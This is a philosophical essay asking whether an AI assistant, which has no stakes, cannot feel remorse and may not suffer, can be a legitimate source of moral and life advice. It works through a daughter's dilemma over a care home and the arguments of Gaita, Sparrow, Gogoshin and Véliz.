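# Can an agent without stakes or remorse be a legitimate source of life advice?

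## What life advice is, and three ways an adviser can lack legitimacy

Life advice is counsel to a particular person about what to do in their own life, such as whether to marry, leave a job, forgive a brother or have another child. People have long taken such questions to friends, relatives, priests, therapists and newspaper columnists. Philosophers disagree about what entitles an adviser to be heard, especially when the question is partly moral. Some hold that moral advice has authority only when it comes from someone who can suffer, grieve, feel remorse or answer for what they say. Others care only about reliability, meaning how often an adviser's counsel is right, or leads to good results, in the cases where people seek it.

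Many people now ask AI assistants the same questions and get fluent, often sensible answers at any hour. An assistant has no parents to look after and no marriage to lose, and nobody has established that it can suffer or feel remorse. A dispute that was once mostly about imaginary advisers is therefore now about one that people consult.

### A daughter's promise

A woman might ask whether she should move her father into a care home. He is an eighty-two-year-old widower with dementia who lives with her. Six years ago, when he was still well, he asked her never to put him in a home, and she promised. He now gets up at night and has twice left the house in his slippers. She has cut her working week to three days, sleeps badly and has started to shout at him. A care home twenty minutes away has a free room and will hold it for a fortnight.

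Some of what she needs is factual, such as how fast the illness will progress, whether the home has enough staff at night, what a night carer would cost, and whether an alarm on the front door would do nearly as well. Other parts of her question are prudential, meaning they concern what would be good for her, including her job, savings, health and marriage. Whether the promise still binds her, and how much of her own life she owes him, are moral questions. Neither of them foresaw nights like these when she made the promise, and the only person who could release her from it may no longer understand the request.

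The factual and moral parts of her question overlap. "Would he be happier there?" sounds factual, but any answer assumes a view of what happiness is for a man who has forgotten the afternoon by evening. The moral question also depends on the facts, because if a night carer would keep him safe, she may be able to keep her promise. An adviser who sticks to the facts ignores the promise she is losing sleep over, but may overlook practical help such as a door alarm if he talks only about the promise.

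### Commands, decisions and information

The same sentence, such as "Don't move him," can be advice or an order. In *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on the state, Hobbes distinguished the two by the reasons given for them. Someone who commands gives no reason beyond his own will, while someone who counsels argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes concluded that nobody can have a duty to take advice, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. If the daughter had bound herself to do whatever her brother said, his words would have become commands.

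Joshua Habgood-Coote (2024) gives a domestic example of the contrast in *Thinking Together*. A parent tells a teenager going to a party to be home by 10:30 and not to drink more than two beers. In this household, the curfew is a rule, and the teenager can only plead with the parent to change it. The drinking limit is advice. Good advice rests on reasons that existed before anyone gave it, so if the teenager argues well against the limit, the parent has to withdraw it.

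Advising someone also doesn't include deciding for them. Habgood-Coote describes a man who asks a friend how to train for a marathon. She writes him a plan and he adopts it, but then she starts ringing him early to get him up, dropping off meals and booking his physiotherapy. This may help, but she has made his project a joint one, and he could fairly tell her to go away. On Habgood-Coote's account, adviser and advisee think about a problem together as if they shared it, but the problem, the reasons that bear on it and the responsibility for settling it remain the advisee's. Someone who decides on another person's behalf takes that responsibility away from them. The daughter is deciding about the care home for her father rather than advising him, which is part of why she wants advice herself.

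Advice is harder to separate from information, and there may be no sharp border between them. A leaflet on the stages of dementia is information. If a nurse who has heard the daughter's story tells her the same facts because they bear on her choice, the nurse is giving advice, even without recommending anything. Habgood-Coote argues that even a friend who only asks good questions is advising. He cites the linguist Miriam Locher, who found that 52% of the advisory moves in 280 online advice columns were declarative statements, 31% were imperatives urging some action, and 9% were questions that invited the reader to reflect. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, similarly complain that research on decision-making has typically counted only recommendations of a particular option as advice. They add recommendations against an option, information about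 the options, and guidance on how to decide.

Which of these the daughter needs depends on where she is stuck. If the decision is too hard for her to judge, she may want a plain recommendation, and if she lacks facts, she wants facts. But even with the facts and good judgement, she may still want a companion to think it through with because the decision matters so much. That companion need not know more than she does.

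### Moral deference

Suppose her priest tells her that the promise no longer binds. If he explains why and she comes to see it herself, his word prompted her belief, but the belief no longer depends on it. If she believes it only because he does, she is deferring to him. Moral deference is holding a moral belief because someone else holds it, without relying on the reasons for it. This definition follows Howell (2012), who asks in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* what would be wrong with getting moral beliefs from an imaginary phone app.

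Howell sets aside cases in which a person merely acts on someone else's judgement, as he might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any view on whether it looks good. The daughter could likewise book the room on the priest's say-so and remain undecided about the promise. Where she does take on a belief, it matters what she is borrowing:

- She might accept a doctor's verdict that it would be wrong to keep her father at home, because the doctor knows how often such patients fall. What she borrows here is really medical knowledge, and Howell calls this empirical moral deference.
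- She might ask the priest to weigh two values she already holds, keeping her word and protecting her father, and accept his total. This is derivative moral deference.
- She might adopt from him a value she never had, say that a promise to a parent outlasts every change of circumstance. Howell's term is foundational moral deference.

He finds them more troubling in that order.

### Three meanings of "legitimate"

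People who call an adviser legitimate may mean that the advice is likely enough to be right, or useful enough, to be worth heeding. They may mean that the adviser has standing, which is the entitlement to say a certain thing to a certain person, whether or not it is true. Or they may mean that the adviser is answerable, which means others can ask the adviser to justify a statement and hold the adviser responsible if it was wrong. Human advisers often have one of these qualities without the others.

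A retired dementia nurse on a bus overhears the daughter on the phone and tells her to visit the home at night, unannounced, before she decides. The advice is excellent, and the nurse writes down her name and number so the daughter can call to complain if it goes wrong. But nobody invited her into the conversation. In *Understanding Standing*, Herstein (2017) discusses "mind your own business" objections, which challenge the speaker's place in the matter rather than the merits of the intervention. Unsolicited advice also grates because advising is intimate, as Habgood-Coote argues in *Recognise the point of giving advice and you can do it better*. An adviser has to see the problem through the other person's wishes and priorities, which are normally private, and an uninvited adviser presumes a right to open them up. An invitation removes most of this problem. If the daughter had asked, the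 nurse would have had all the standing she needed, even with no stake in what happened to the father.

The hypocritical friend moved her own mother into a home at the first inconvenience, and now tells the daughter that a promise is a promise and that she should be ashamed of herself. On the practice Herstein describes, the daughter may dismiss the friend's demand without weighing it ("who are you to say?"), but only the demand. If there are good reasons for keeping the promise, they exist whether or not the friend mentions them, and her hypocrisy doesn't weaken them.

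Hall goes further in *The Impossibility of Hypocritical Advice*, arguing that advice cannot be hypocritical. To blame someone is to make a demand on them as a fellow member of a moral community, and on Hall's view hypocrites lose the standing to do that by showing too little commitment to the norm. An adviser only points out reasons, and needs only to know them. Someone who has smoked for thirty years is badly placed to reproach another smoker, but may know better than most what smoking does. So the daughter should listen if the friend drops the reproach and says that her own mother stopped talking in the second month, and that she has been sorry ever since.

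Hall considers the objection that a client who spots a burger wrapper in the dietitian's bin may reasonably wonder whether the dietitian believes in healthy eating. Hall replies that this is a doubt about whether the dietitian knows the subject, and that it would apply just as well to an ignorant adviser with good eating habits. That seems right, though in practice people reproach and advise at the same time. When the psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues described a father who tells his seventeen-year-old son not to drink or smoke pot, though the father did so at that age, 56.8% of respondents called him hypocritical. Hall suspects that some respondents thought the father was making a demand, while others thought he was offering guidance.

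Then an unsigned letter arrives. The writer says the night staff sedate residents to keep them quiet, and urges the daughter to look elsewhere. The writer may be a former employee who saw it happen and has every right to warn her, and she would be foolish not to look into it. But she can't ask how the writer knows, or whether the home sacked the writer last month, and if the story is false, nobody will be held responsible.

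Unlike the letter-writer, her brother loves their father, has as much right to speak as anyone, and will see her every Christmas if he turns out to be wrong. But his advice is poor, because he hasn't visited since the spring and thinks their father is just a bit forgetful.

Hobbes would have limited advisers' answerability. He argued that whoever asks for counsel permits the counsellor to say what he thinks best, and so can't fairly punish him for it afterwards, unless he advised breaking the law. This rule protects candour, but Hobbes was thinking largely of sovereigns and their advisers, and it fits badly with doctors and solicitors, whom clients can sue for careless advice. Habgood-Coote's view that advisers help without sharing responsibility for the decision doesn't imply Hobbes's rule, since an adviser can leave the decision entirely to the daughter and still be responsible for the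 quality of the help.

### What an adviser may lack

Someone who objects that an adviser "has no skin in the game" or "has never been through it" could have any of several deficiencies in mind.

- A stake in the outcome. The brother has one, because the home's fees would eat into his inheritance. A social worker who visits once has none.
- A cost for being wrong. The social worker could lose her job over careless advice, even though the father's fate makes no difference to her own life. The writer of the unsigned letter risks almost nothing.
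- Experience of the same trouble. The friend has been through it. A young priest with two healthy parents hasn't.
- The capacity to suffer. Practically no human adviser lacks this, so comparisons among human advisers can't show by themselves whether it matters.
- Remorse. A swindler may suffer a great deal over his own misfortunes and feel none for the people he ruined.

"Stakes" here means whatever an adviser stands to gain or lose, either from the outcome or from having given the advice, so it covers both the first and the second item. Having more at stake does not always make someone a better adviser. Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his interests not conflict with those of the person he counsels. He treated vehemence as a sign of such a conflict, since an adviser who presses hard is probably pressing for himself. By that standard, the brother's inheritance counts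 against him.

Hobbes also put a limit on the value of experience. He thought that where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, someone who has learned the rule gives better counsel than someone with any amount of experience, and that the most experienced person judges best only where there is no such rule. The daughter's question about fees is governed by rules. Her question about the promise doesn't seem to be, but it's a separate question whether having faced such a choice makes anyone wiser about it.

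Suffering is also easy to confuse with shared fate, which means being subject to the same basic conditions as the person advised, such as illness, loss, ageing and death. The young priest has never nursed a parent with dementia, but he will grow old, and his parents will die.

### Regret, guilt and remorse

The arguments about advisers depend on a stricter sense of "remorse" than people usually use. Suppose a doctor advised the move, the daughter agreed, and her father caught an infection in the home and died within a month.

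Anyone who hears of this may regret it, a neighbour as well as the doctor. The English philosopher Bernard Williams took the central thought in regret to be something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". Scarre's *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* defends and develops this claim.

Unlike the neighbour, the doctor can also think, "I wish I hadn't advised it." Williams called this agent-regret. His example was a lorry driver who hits and kills a child despite driving with perfect care. Bystanders can regret the death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, holds that the driver can feel this while being sure that he was not at fault, though some philosophers think he must at least suspect himself. Wojtowicz also argues that a person can feel agent-regret without being sorry about the result. A member of a firing squad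 may believe that the convict deserved to die and still wish that he hadn't fired. Similarly, an adviser could be convinced that the move was best for everyone and still be unhappy at having talked a daughter out of her promise.

Guilt involves fault. If the doctor never opened the father's notes, guilt would be appropriate even if the father had thrived, just as a drunk driver can feel guilty after getting home without hitting anyone. Remorse is the pained recognition of having wronged a particular person. The doctor would feel remorse if it hurt him to see what his carelessness did to this woman and her father. Writers on these emotions word their definitions differently, but Morton thinks most of them understand the contrasts in roughly the same way.

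Whether agent-regret makes sense is more contentious. Sussman (2014) examines the outlook Williams attacked, which recognises mere regret and full remorse but nothing in between, and asks whether it leads to anything absurd. Sussman notes something paradoxical in saying that the driver should blame himself when other people with the same beliefs about the accident should not blame him. The same puzzle arises for advisers, who are often blameless when their advice turns out badly because they took care, reasoned well and were unlucky. Remorse would be misplaced in those cases, whatever one thinks of agent-regret. So the fact that an adviser has never felt remorse proves little, since they may never have wronged anyone they advised. The philosophers who make remorse a condition of moral authority are concerned instead with an adviser who could wrong the daughter badly and be incapable of feeling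 remorse.

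## The argument that moral authority comes from a life and the capacity for remorse

In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Raimond Gaita (2004) puts remorse at the centre of moral life. His main example is a Dutchwoman who sheltered three Jews during the war. She was also part of a plot to kill Hitler, and after some days she asked the three to leave, because the plot would have collapsed if anyone had found them in her house. The Nazis murdered all three within days. She later said that her strongest reason for hating Hitler was that he had turned her into a murderess.

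No court would have convicted her, and Gaita thinks nobody could seriously accuse her, but he still regards her remorse as clear-sighted. Bernard Williams kept the word "remorse" for voluntary wrongs and used "agent-regret" for people like the blameless lorry driver. Gaita thinks a person can be responsible for something terrible, and rightly feel remorse for it, without being to blame. On his view, even an adviser who took every care might have reason for remorse.

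Gaita also thinks remorse is how people come to see what they did and how real their victim was, not just a bad feeling that follows wrongdoing and discourages a repeat. A remorseful murderer is haunted by his particular victim rather than by the rule he broke. Remorse is also lonely. People who are grieving or dying can draw comfort from others in the same position, but Gaita thinks someone who takes comfort from other people's guilt is evading his own.

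Gaita thinks remorse is part of what gives moral words their meaning. The philosopher Peter Singer once asked whether failing to give money to Oxfam differs morally from going to India and shooting a few peasants, though he concluded that calling the failure to give murder was too harsh. Gaita imagines finding Singer about to hang himself because he forgot to renew his bank order to the charity. People would think Singer had lost his mind, not that he was a saint. Gaita infers that we can't seriously call an act murder if a murderer's remorse over it would make no sense. He adds that someone who claims to know what evil he did in shooting people, but feels no remorse, doesn't understand his own words. If so, an adviser who could never feel remorse would have only a superficial understanding of "wrong".

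### Problems that nobody can hand over

A climber who can't work out the best way off a mountain can pass the problem to his partner, because it only happened to be his. Gaita thinks moral problems are different. Someone who has to make a moral decision by Monday can't go to a professor of ethics on Friday evening, explain that he is busy all weekend, and ask for a solution by Monday morning. He may ask for advice, act on it and afterwards call it right, but he has to do the thinking himself.

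Gaita draws on the philosopher Peter Winch, who wrote about Captain Vere in Melville's *Billy Budd*. Vere hangs a sailor whom he believes to be innocent before God. Winch found that he couldn't have done this, but he didn't conclude that Vere was wrong. He thought that in such a case, deciding is part of finding out what one ought to do, and that this is a discovery about oneself. So one daughter might discover that she cannot break her word to her father, and another, with the same father and the same offer of a room, might discover that she can, without either having made a mistake.

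### Having something to say

Gaita doubts that anyone would seek moral advice from a person who has lost all interest in morality, though a scientist who has recently lost all interest in their subject can still answer questions about it correctly. He describes a bitter man who asks for help from someone who has thought hard about such troubles but is now too weary to respond to his bitterness. In Gaita's phrase, this adviser has nothing to say, and the man has a right to be angry if the adviser recites the old conclusions anyway, even if they are true and relevant.

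People who have something to say needn't say anything new. A listener may have heard the same words many times and only now take them in. Gaita says such people "stand behind" their words, meaning that they speak out of what they have made of their own lives. In his 2025 essay *The irreducible humanity of others*, he describes how his father and his father's friend Hora gave him his sense of what morality is. His father was a blacksmith with little schooling who once contemplated murder and later suffered a psychosis, so this kind of authority doesn't require a spotless record.

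Advice can also be bad without being false or illogical. If a biologist describes animals sentimentally, colleagues can check the claims, and the sentimentality only explains any errors they find. Gaita contrasts this with a person who lights a candle on each anniversary of a dog's death, believing that this expresses something deep. He thinks the fault in this belief is its sentimentality, whether or not the person has any false beliefs about dogs. If the priest told the daughter that her father would always live in her heart, wherever he slept, she couldn't refute him, but she could fairly complain that he was being shallow. Some dog owners will disagree about the candle, and Gaita has no rule for correcting them. He says that in the end only an example of unsentimental feeling can expose a sentimental one.

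He thinks that understanding of this kind necessarily takes time, so not even God could put it into someone's head instantly. He illustrates this with Polus, who argues with Socrates in Plato's *Gorgias*. If Polus had found a blackboard setting out Socrates' argument that it is better to suffer evil than to do it, he might have accepted every step and still not understood what Socrates understood.

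Gaita applied the same thought to machines in the book's chapter on moral understanding, where he asked what it could mean to say to a machine "surely you can't think that". He was asking whether there is anyone there who could take the words back. Chatbots now revise their answers when people say such things to them, but that doesn't settle his question. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly treats a model's outputs as things that people assess, rather than commitments the model makes.

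### Sparrow's three cases

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) applies these ideas to AI. Sparrow, a former student in Gaita's seminars, also draws on Gaita's 1989 essay *The Personal in Ethics*. He mainly criticizes the project of building machines that act ethically, but he begins with advice and compares three men.

Adam's father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It reproduces very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its recommendation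 and sleeps easily that night, confident that he did the right thing.

Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant friend recommends. Charles's car is making a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage that a friend has found reliable and acts on the mechanic's advice without further thought.

Sparrow finds nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do, and thinks they might be foolish to do anything else. If the advice turns out badly, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly on the information they had. But Sparrow calls Adam's behaviour a caricature of moral reasoning. If Adam later decides that he chose wrongly, his remorse will be about his own decision, and it won't help that he took the best advice available.

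As it applies to advice, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. Nobody else can take it over, and any remorse about the decision will be that person's own.
2. Moral advice therefore differs from advice about mortgages or cars. Its weight depends on the adviser's moral authority, and nobody can calculate an adviser's reliability in such matters.
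3. Moral authority comes from an adviser's life history, character and demeanour, and listeners recognise it partly by face, voice and body.
4. Machines have no lives of the right kind, and no faces or bodies expressive enough for anyone to tell a wise machine from a foolish one.
5. So machines have no moral authority, and the moral advice they give is at best like a book's.

The book Sparrow has in mind is something like an ethics textbook, which can explain how to calculate expected utility or point out questions of character that Adam had overlooked. Such help is equally good whoever supplies it, but Sparrow thinks it too often fails to move people. He thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma and can bring out what is at stake. He also thinks this advice can't be separated from the person giving it, since a sentiment that is profound when a moral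 exemplar expresses it can be banal when printed on a tea towel.

### Whether Adam's responsibility counts against machines

Sparrow himself says that no advice, from anyone, relieves a person of a moral decision, so Adam's continuing responsibility can't count against machines in particular. He would have been equally open to criticism if he had phoned a wise uncle, done as he was told and slept just as well. The expert in Gaita's story about the Monday deadline is also human, a professor.

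The three cases don't show whether the problem is the adviser or the way Adam uses it, because he both consults a machine and stops thinking. A fairer comparison would include a man who asks the same app the same question, argues with the answer, sits with his father for an hour and then decides. It would be much harder to call that man shallow.

*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023), a reply to Sparrow, gives a version of the case in which Adam is stuck and running out of time. He considers flipping a coin, which seems flippant, and then wonders whom to ask. Nobody knows his father better than he does. But an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices, and it offers to help. Adam thinks about it and agrees that Hal is best placed to advise him. He accepts that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with the decision either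 way.

Gogoshin seems right to expect that readers won't criticise this Adam. But much of the improvement comes from Adam no longer supposing that someone else has made the decision. The example is less persuasive about Hal, because a forecast of what a person would choose is not in itself a reason to choose it. If the daughter has kept every promise she has made, an assistant that knew her well would predict that she'll keep this one, just when she needs to ask whether she should. And if Winch is right that people find out what they ought to do partly by deciding, a forecast can't do that for them. Gogoshin accepts part of this point, holding that a good adviser should also raise considerations the person had missed.

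Machines could still encourage the kind of deference that Sparrow dislikes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who adopted an AI's moral prescriptions as their own standards without reasoning for themselves. But a domineering priest can have the same effect, so this objection applies to anyone who advises badly.

### What a missing life takes away

Books have changed many lives, so comparing an adviser to one is no great insult. Gaita writes of living with Plato, Augustine and Simone Weil in a community where thinking about the dead makes them present. In *Good and Evil* he says that when reading leads people to see the full humanity of a group they had despised, they find it in plays, novels and poetry. So on his account a moral teacher needn't be in the room, or even alive. He cares that a particular person's voice comes through in the work. By that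 standard, a machine's advice is more like the argument on the blackboard than like Augustine's writing.

Gogoshin doubts that even this much is necessary. Someone might read a message on a tea towel, put there by a stranger who probably just wanted to sell the towel, and still decide after some thought to apply it in their own relationships. A defender of Sparrow could answer that the reader supplied all the depth. That may be so, but the same is true of much human advice. A friend's casual remark can be meaningful because of what the listener is going through.

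Suppose the daughter finds a letter signed by her dead aunt, who nursed the daughter's grandmother at home for years. According to the letter, the aunt never minded the nights or the money, but she was sorry about the shouting and thought she would have been kinder as a visitor. The letter changes how the daughter sees her choice, but then she learns that a cousin produced it with a chatbot.

The letter still has some value. She can still ask whether her father would be better off with a patient visitor than an exhausted nurse, and the answer doesn't depend on who raised the question. But she no longer has what she had believed was the testimony of a woman she knew, who had lived with this choice and been sorry about the shouting. She has also lost a reason to take the thought seriously when it seemed too convenient, namely that it came from someone who had kept her own mother at home. The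 cousin's deception is a separate wrong, because the letter would have lacked this testimony even if he had labelled it honestly.

A chatbot could instead report truthfully what hundreds of carers have written about their regrets. That might be better evidence than one aunt's word, though the experience would still belong to the carers. Sparrow and Flenady have also examined whether a machine can give testimony at all.

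*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) qualifies the idea that a machine has no past. A language model that gives harmful advice in one conversation doesn't remember it in the next, or have any commitment to putting it right, unless the provider stores a record outside the model. But design decisions, training data and safety training all shape what the model produces, so it has a moral history of a kind, spread across an institution and hard to trace. Users might reasonably trust or distrust an assistant because of that history, much as they would a hospital, but it isn't the history of an adviser who has wronged someone and come to understand it.

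### Life history and an expressive face

Sparrow mentions lives, faces and bodies together, as if they were one requirement, but a dead author has a life history and no face for the reader to watch. Gaita's most important example is nearly the reverse, since he describes how a nun behaved but tells the reader almost nothing else about her. As a young man he worked on a psychiatric ward where many patients had been for twenty years or more, and where friends and relatives had abandoned them. The nun treated the patients without a trace of condescension, and Gaita says that her behaviour convinced him that they were fully his equals. *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method* (2009) emphasises how much bodily response and feeling matter in his account of what people mean to one another.

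Sparrow requires both a life, which gives an adviser something to express, and a face and a voice, which help other people judge whether what is expressed is genuine. He wants the face because he thinks we can call remorse genuine only if we can tell it from a fake, and that no amount of output from a machine would remove the doubt about its remorse. He likewise argues that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because nobody can tell wise machines from foolish ones.

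The demand for a face seems too strong. People who have corresponded for years without meeting can learn to recognise each other's glibness and self-pity. A face can also mislead, and Gaita warns against charisma, which he thinks gives words no more weight than shouting does. An assistant with a convincing face would still not have lived a life, so the missing life is the more serious objection.

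In *On Moral Understanding*, a doctoral thesis that draws on Gaita's work on remorse, Levy argues that the authority to criticize someone morally depends on having a relationship with them, such as friendship, trust or fellowship. This would explain why the daughter might accept a rebuke from an old friend that she would resent from a wiser stranger. It also complicates the case against machines, because some people trust their assistants and think of them as friends. To deny the assistant this authority, a critic would have to explain why a friendship felt only on one side isn't enough.

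### Whether anyone can measure moral reliability

Sparrow claims that because ethics is personal, we cannot calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. He is right that nobody can check the daughter's decision against a single correct answer. If two daughters in her position could decide differently without either being wrong, even perfect hindsight wouldn't reveal one.

But Sparrow also insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that some speakers are wise while others are foolish. People often recognise a wise adviser by the advice they have given before. Perhaps the daughter once took her aunt's advice about a quarrel with her brother, and later saw that the aunt had understood it better than she had. The aunt then has a track record, even if the daughter couldn't express it as a percentage. People can also use clear cases. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to know that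 an adviser who saw nothing wrong with locking a confused man in alone all day would be a bad one. Precise scores for hard dilemmas may well be impossible, but that doesn't mean people can't judge advisers, human or artificial, by how well they have advised before.

### Whether an adviser needs remorse

Gogoshin accepts that remorse matters in human morality. Imagining how guilty we would feel often guides our choices, remorse punishes and reforms us when we act badly, and we tend to trust people's good will only when we see that they can feel remorse. But these are facts about human beings, and Gogoshin suggests that something incapable of remorse might still detect what matters morally and be moved by it. Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from weakness, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention rather than ignorance, and that a machine may be better than a person at following its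 own advice. That advantage matters less in a machine that only gives advice than in one that acts.

Gaita would reply that an agent incapable of remorse has no serious understanding of wrongdoing with which to detect anything. He admits that this depends on a conception of morality that philosophy cannot prove right. His own example raises a further difficulty. He says that the Dutchwoman's response taught him the moral significance of what she had done, but he learned this from her account, without having sent anyone to their death himself. Presumably he could learn it only because he too was capable of remorse, but the example doesn't show what that capacity added.

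People who feel remorse do not always learn from it. In *Evil*, an online commentary on Gaita's book, the writer does not regret the end of a first marriage but is full of remorse for the pain caused along the way. The writer hopes this has influenced the second marriage but admits to falling into harmful habits not radically different from the old ones.

An assistant might point out to the daughter that her father asked for the promise because he feared being abandoned, and that he would be frightened if she moved him on a day when she couldn't stay. Both points matter morally, and they are just as useful to her whether or not the adviser can feel remorse. She would have good reason to worry about a human adviser incapable of remorse, since such a person may not care what happens to her or her father. The same incapacity is harder to interpret in a machine, whose carefulness may not depend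 on remorse.

### "Speaking personally"

Gaita presents much of his philosophy as testimony to encounters such as the one with the nun. The philosopher Christopher Hamilton objects that this testimony establishes far less than Gaita needs, because most readers haven't had these encounters and some have had experiences that suggest different conclusions. Someone could watch the nun and think the patients would have been better off with some practical help. What people take from an example depends on their temperament. Gaita writes that "we" are inescapably judged in the light of such goodness, but Hamilton thinks Gaita is entitled to report only that he, being the kind of person he is, can't help judging people that way.

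Hamilton also asks whether someone who speaks personally is speaking as the man who pays the laundry bills or in a voice he adopted for one book. And he complains that Gaita praises saints while leaving out their lives. By Hamilton's account, Mother Teresa, one of Gaita's examples, was imperious and accepted large sums from con men. This complaint is awkward for anyone who thinks that moral authority comes from a life, because listeners usually know only a small and flattering part of an adviser's life.

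Gaita replies that after being moved by someone, people must ask whether they were naive, gullible or sentimental. In his 2025 essay he still describes moral thinking as both personal and an effort to see things as they really are. The checks are worth making. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the chatbot's advice swayed people whether or not it came with reasons, so influence doesn't prove authority. But people have to make Gaita's checks with the same sensibility that was moved, and two honest people could make them carefully and still disagree about the nun.

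This suggests that moral authority would be a poor public test of who may give advice, because people will disagree about which lives confer it. It does not show that machines have moral authority.

### The promise and the shouting

The argument doesn't apply to much of what the daughter needs to know. The number of night staff and the price of a carer are questions of fact, like the noise in Charles's car, and she can get the answers from any accurate source. Sparrow agrees that much of the advice people seek on moral decisions is really about facts, such as what Adam's father's life would be like if he survived.

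An assistant might suggest that when her father asked for the promise, he was really asking her not to abandon him. She can test this against her memory of the conversation six years ago, and if it fits, she has understood something for herself. She should be warier if the assistant simply declares that the promise no longer binds her. Once the assistant's reasons run out, she has nothing else to go on, whereas with her aunt she could have relied on what she knew of her aunt's life. The young priest might do no better if he gave the same verdict in a hurry between appointments.

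She may also confess that she shouts at her father, and the assistant may reply that many exhausted carers do the same. Gaita would call any comfort she took from this corrupt, because it comes from other people's guilt. That is too severe, since knowing that other carers shout can help her understand the strain she is under. But the reply also draws attention away from her father, whom she may have frightened. Gaita thinks remorse is corrupt without a serious concern to make amends where possible. An assistant could help her make amends as well as a friend could, perhaps by suggesting that she apologise to him even if he won't remember it, and by finding a night carer for the fortnight in which she has to decide.

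## The argument that an adviser must be able to suffer, grieve or share our condition

An adviser who can't feel remorse might still feel pain, miss people and be afraid of dying. Some philosophers think moral advice has to come from someone with these more basic capacities. Nobody has settled whether any AI system feels anything, but the arguments below assume that current ones don't.

If the daughter told an assistant "you have no idea what this is like", she might mean that nothing has ever hurt it, that it has nobody to lose, that it will never be old, or that it has never sat up all night with a confused parent. Any of these separate complaints might show that the assistant's advice will be worse. But it might show only that the assistant doesn't fully understand its advice, which could still be good, or that she would miss something else a person could give her, such as company.

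### Having felt pain

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, meaning someone who acts for moral reasons and bears responsibility for what they do. Her zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but they don't rejoice at saving a life or feel guilty about taking one. She concludes that they couldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms can't be either, for roughly these reasons:

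1. A moral agent responds to moral reasons as reasons, and doesn't merely behave as they require.
2. To respond to someone's pain as a reason, an agent has to understand what it is to be in pain.
3. Only a being that has felt pain understands this.
4. Zombies and algorithms have never felt anything.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, since it has no idea what hurting is. Véliz thinks that for a machine that feels nothing, "values" can only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

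Véliz doesn't require an adviser to have had the same experience. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She thinks some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, though she grants that closer experience narrows the gap. So her argument doesn't count against the young priest with two healthy parents, or against practically any other human adviser. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) draws a similar line, at having a central nervous system. It grants that AI systems can build elaborate symbolic representations of suffering, but holds that they can never grasp its meaning. Its example is that people know "in our bones" that they must relieve a child's suffering. This describes well why people act, but it doesn't show what an adviser who lacked that bodily knowledge would get wrong.

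Véliz gives a better idea of what that might be when she describes feeling as an internal laboratory, in which people try out an action before they do it and flinch if they imagine it hurting someone. An adviser who flinches may notice things that nobody has mentioned. If the daughter writes that her father "gets a bit upset" when a stranger washes him, anyone who has been ashamed of being undressed can guess that he is ashamed too.

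The nearest human test involves people born insensitive to pain. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The patients knew as much as the others about how painful situations described in words would be, and were about as good at reading pain in faces. But they gave lower and more variable ratings to video clips of painful events in which nobody winced or cried out. Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, those with less emotional empathy tended to rate others' pain lower.

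This doesn't refute Véliz, because the patients had presumably been frightened and unhappy, which may be all the experience she requires. But it does suggest that people can learn a great deal about a kind of pain they have rarely or never felt, and that they are most likely to underrate it when the person in pain doesn't show it. An assistant that reads the daughter's messages gets descriptions in words, which the patients handled well, but she may leave out whatever she is too tired or ashamed to describe.

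Véliz also argues that programs can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. A machine told not to make people cry would wrongly object to vaccinating children. The programmer could add an exception, but other cases would always need exceptions too. This is a fair criticism of systems that run on explicit rules, but it fits language models less well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, report that current models can pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases. They cite a study in which evaluators rated the models' moral reasoning as human-level or better when those features were clear, and as below human level when they weren't. This weakness resembles the patients' trouble with the silent video clips, though the cause may be quite different.

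Véliz's main concern is responsibility. She says nobody minds whether a program that counts words in Shakespeare is moved by him, because the count is the same either way. She thinks morality is different, because when people come to harm, they want to know whom to blame and whether it was intentional. Advice resembles both cases. The adviser's nature matters a great deal if the daughter wants to know who will answer for a bad recommendation, but much less if she only wants to know whether the move would frighten her father. So the argument gives some reason to think that the assistant doesn't fully understand its own advice, but it gives a reason to expect worse advice mainly where the daughter leaves out something important and the assistant doesn't ask.

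### Being able to grieve

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote that a person who cares about something "makes himself vulnerable to losses". Mason and Dougherty quote him in *Mourning and the Recognition of Value* to support the view that people can make themselves invulnerable only by failing to love. If that is right, an adviser that can't grieve can't value anyone, and arguably can't grasp what the daughter stands to lose.

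Grief also seems to reflect how much a loss matters. Mason and Dougherty point out that someone who mourned a guinea pig more than their mother would usually be responding wrongly. A person who has mourned both knows the difference from experience, whereas an assistant can only know that people value their mothers more.

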